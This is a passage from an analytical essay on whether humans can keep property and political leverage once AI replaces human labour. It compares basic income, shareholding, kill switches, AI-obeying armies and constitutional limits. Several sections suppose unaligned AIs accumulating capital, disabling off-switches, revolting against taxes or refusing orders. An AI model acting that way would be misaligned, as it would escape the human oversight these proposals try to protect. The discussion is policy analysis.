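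The evidence from these countries is mixed. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by the same autocrat since the 1970s. By 2010, deaths among young children had fallen from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. So a government that doesn't need its people's taxes may still look after them. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose work Drago and Laine use, attribute Oman's generosity to the ruler's fear of revolt. If they are right, the comparison supports the pessimists, because revolt is one of the threats that automation would weaken.

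Norway is a better precedent for people who hope to keep their wealth. Oil provides part of its income, and its state investment fund is worth over $300,000 per citizen. But Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already quite democratic did not. They conclude that democracy is probably necessary to escape a similar curse from AI. We can't infer from Norway whether democracy would be enough, because the country still needs its citizens to run the wells, staff the ministries and serve in the army.

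In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) of the research institute Epoch AI think the argument may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country makes large payments to people whose work it doesn't need, above all the elderly. Rich citizens pay their taxes partly because other taxpayers fund a legal system that punishes cheats. Trammell and Ho see no law of nature that would prevent such an arrangement from lasting indefinitely.

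States pay pensions to people who no longer work, which is a counterexample to the claim that states care only for people who are useful to them. But pensioners vote, their children work and serve in the army, and most taxpayers expect to grow old. AI taxpayers would have no such ties to humans who don't work, so it remains open whether they would support them.

Another criticism is that people would resist these changes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar accounts describe feedback that worsens the problem but omit feedback that would limit it, such as political movements and open conflict. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and expectations about AI could likewise cause upheaval before AI can replace most workers.

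Jedlička is right that the loss of power need not be smooth, and that an early reaction would come while strikes and votes still counted. But Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance and argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that a country that restrained AI could fall behind others that did not. Conflict would not necessarily help human owners either. In Fearon's model, a side that expects to grow weaker may start a war it would otherwise avoid.

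A government could also make people more dependent on it by trying to help them. If it taxed AI companies and paid everyone a generous income, people would be better off, but they would go from funding the state to living on payments it could threaten to stop. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because people would rely on the state to keep acting in their interests instead of relying on the economy to serve them unaided.

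### What could replace the lost leverage?

Trammell and Ho compare proposals for distributing the wealth from AI by how much control they would give people over the capital itself. Their scale runs from people living on gifts to each citizen owning some productive machinery and a device that can redirect it, shut it down or destroy it.

| Scheme | What people would hold | What could end their income |
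|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing | The owners of the machines stop giving |
| Universal basic income | A regular payment from the state | The state stops paying, or companies move out of its reach |
| Sovereign wealth fund | A claim on capital that the state owns | The state keeps the dividends |
| Universal basic capital | Shares in their own names | Courts or companies stop honouring the shares |
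| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Shares, and the power to stop some machines | Somebody disables the switches |

Shares have a practical advantage over a basic income. A shareholder is still entitled to dividends if the company moves abroad, but a government can tax only what remains within its reach. Drago and Laine worry that a country that taxed AI heavily to support its citizens would lose ground to its rivals. Owning shares in those rivals would offset some of that loss.

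Trammell and Ho give several reasons why the state might hand out capital instead of a basic income that people could use to buy shares. People used to living on wages might save too little. Widely spread ownership also protects everyone else by making it harder for a few rich owners to dominate society. Some investments are also cheaper to make on a large scale. The state might also forbid people to sell the capital it gave them. That would protect them from AIs that could persuade them to sell, but it would also stop them from moving their money out of declining companies.

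Workers have influence now because they can stop production by striking, and the kill switch is meant to give owners the same power. Trammell and Ho present the idea partly as an illustration and acknowledge that it could be extremely dangerous if done badly. It also shares a weakness with the off-switches that Salib and Goldstein discuss, since anyone who depended on the machines would have a strong reason to disable the switch. A switch is a form of force, so it would protect owners only while they could defend it.

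#### Aligned AIs

People might not need their own leverage if AIs enforced their claims. One reader of Millidge's essay argued that if developers could build AIs that were both fully aligned and as productive as any others, humans would probably keep most of the capital, even with unaligned AIs around. He imagined an industrial revolution in which aristocrats owned some fraction of the capital and the same fraction of industrialists and workers were devoted to making them richer. Those aristocrats would have had honest managers and understood the new industries. Kulveit and colleagues similarly suggest AI delegates that speak up for people's interests and keep pace with other AIs.

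This would deal with untrustworthy managers and bad bargains, and humans could earn the same return as the unaligned AIs. But humans would still spend some of their wealth, so the unaligned AIs' 40 per cent would grow faster. It also assumes that developers have solved the problem that law and property were supposed to make less important. Partial success would help, because a few reliable AIs could check contracts or audit a company's accounts. But each would have to be loyal to the small owner whose claim it was defending, because an AI that obeyed its developer or the government would be no use to her in a dispute with either.

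#### Control of armed force

Humans who were individually helpless could still be safe if AI soldiers and police obeyed them. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander considers it fairly likely that governments will require AIs to obey them over the companies that made them, or that no group will be strong enough to overthrow the government. Normal democratic rules would then continue, and voters might well agree to tax immortal billionaires who no longer did anything useful. Alexander suggests that the White House could ask AI companies to tell their models to listen to the US government in cases of conflict. Writing apparently in early 2025, he thought this request would be easy to make and could matter enormously later.

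The proposal assumes that AIs will obey orders even when they could profit by refusing, so it too needs a good deal of alignment. It also assumes a government that answers to its people. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* says that only about 13 per cent of the world's population lives in liberal democracies, and that a ruler could use an AI army without persuading thousands of soldiers to go along. The army's software might make an unauthorised coup harder, because only approved commanders could give orders, but it would not restrain those commanders. An obedient army would therefore protect the woman's field only if the person in charge wanted her to keep it.

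#### A stake for AIs

Another approach is to give AIs enough reason to support the system that they tolerate its costs. Most workers today feel no great affection for the strangers whose pensions they fund, but they pay because it is easier than evading tax or leaving the country. AIs with secure property and good prospects might pay for human retirement for the same reason. The 18 per cent income tax that would hold the human share steady in the example seems tolerable, but a 99 per cent tax would probably make AIs leave or revolt.

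This doesn't rely on AIs' kindness, but it works only if AIs can't get the benefits of the system without paying the tax. A single worker can't repeal pensions, and most workers expect to draw one. AIs that owned most of the economy might find it cheaper to change the law than to keep paying the tax. If they could also move to a country with no such tax, other countries would have to cut theirs or lose the business. A common minimum rate would help, but governments would have to agree on it even though each could gain by undercutting the others.

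#### Constitutional limits

People could also try to entrench the rules now. The essay on capital recommends locking in the state's benevolence while people still have leverage, and Norway's experience suggests that institutions that exist before the wealth arrives can survive it. A constitution could cap taxes on a home or guarantee every person a minimum holding of capital, and it could require a majority of human voters to change either rule.

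Such limits bind only if judges apply them and somebody enforces the judgments, as the Cherokee case shows. Even when enforcers are reluctant, requiring a long public process to change a rule gives people who object time to organise, which is some help as long as they can still affect the outcome. Ownership might also survive because everyone with influence during the transition already owns property and has more urgent things to do than redesign property law.

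A clause that protects one human interest can harm another, so the drafters would have to word it carefully. A ban on taking land without compensation would not save the potato field from a tax that takes its whole rent. A cap on all property taxes would save the field, but it would also rule out the tax on AI wealth that could stop the human share from falling. The drafters could protect both the field and the human share by capping taxes only for humans, but the constitution would then contain the distinction between humans and AIs that Grace and Assadi want the law to blur.
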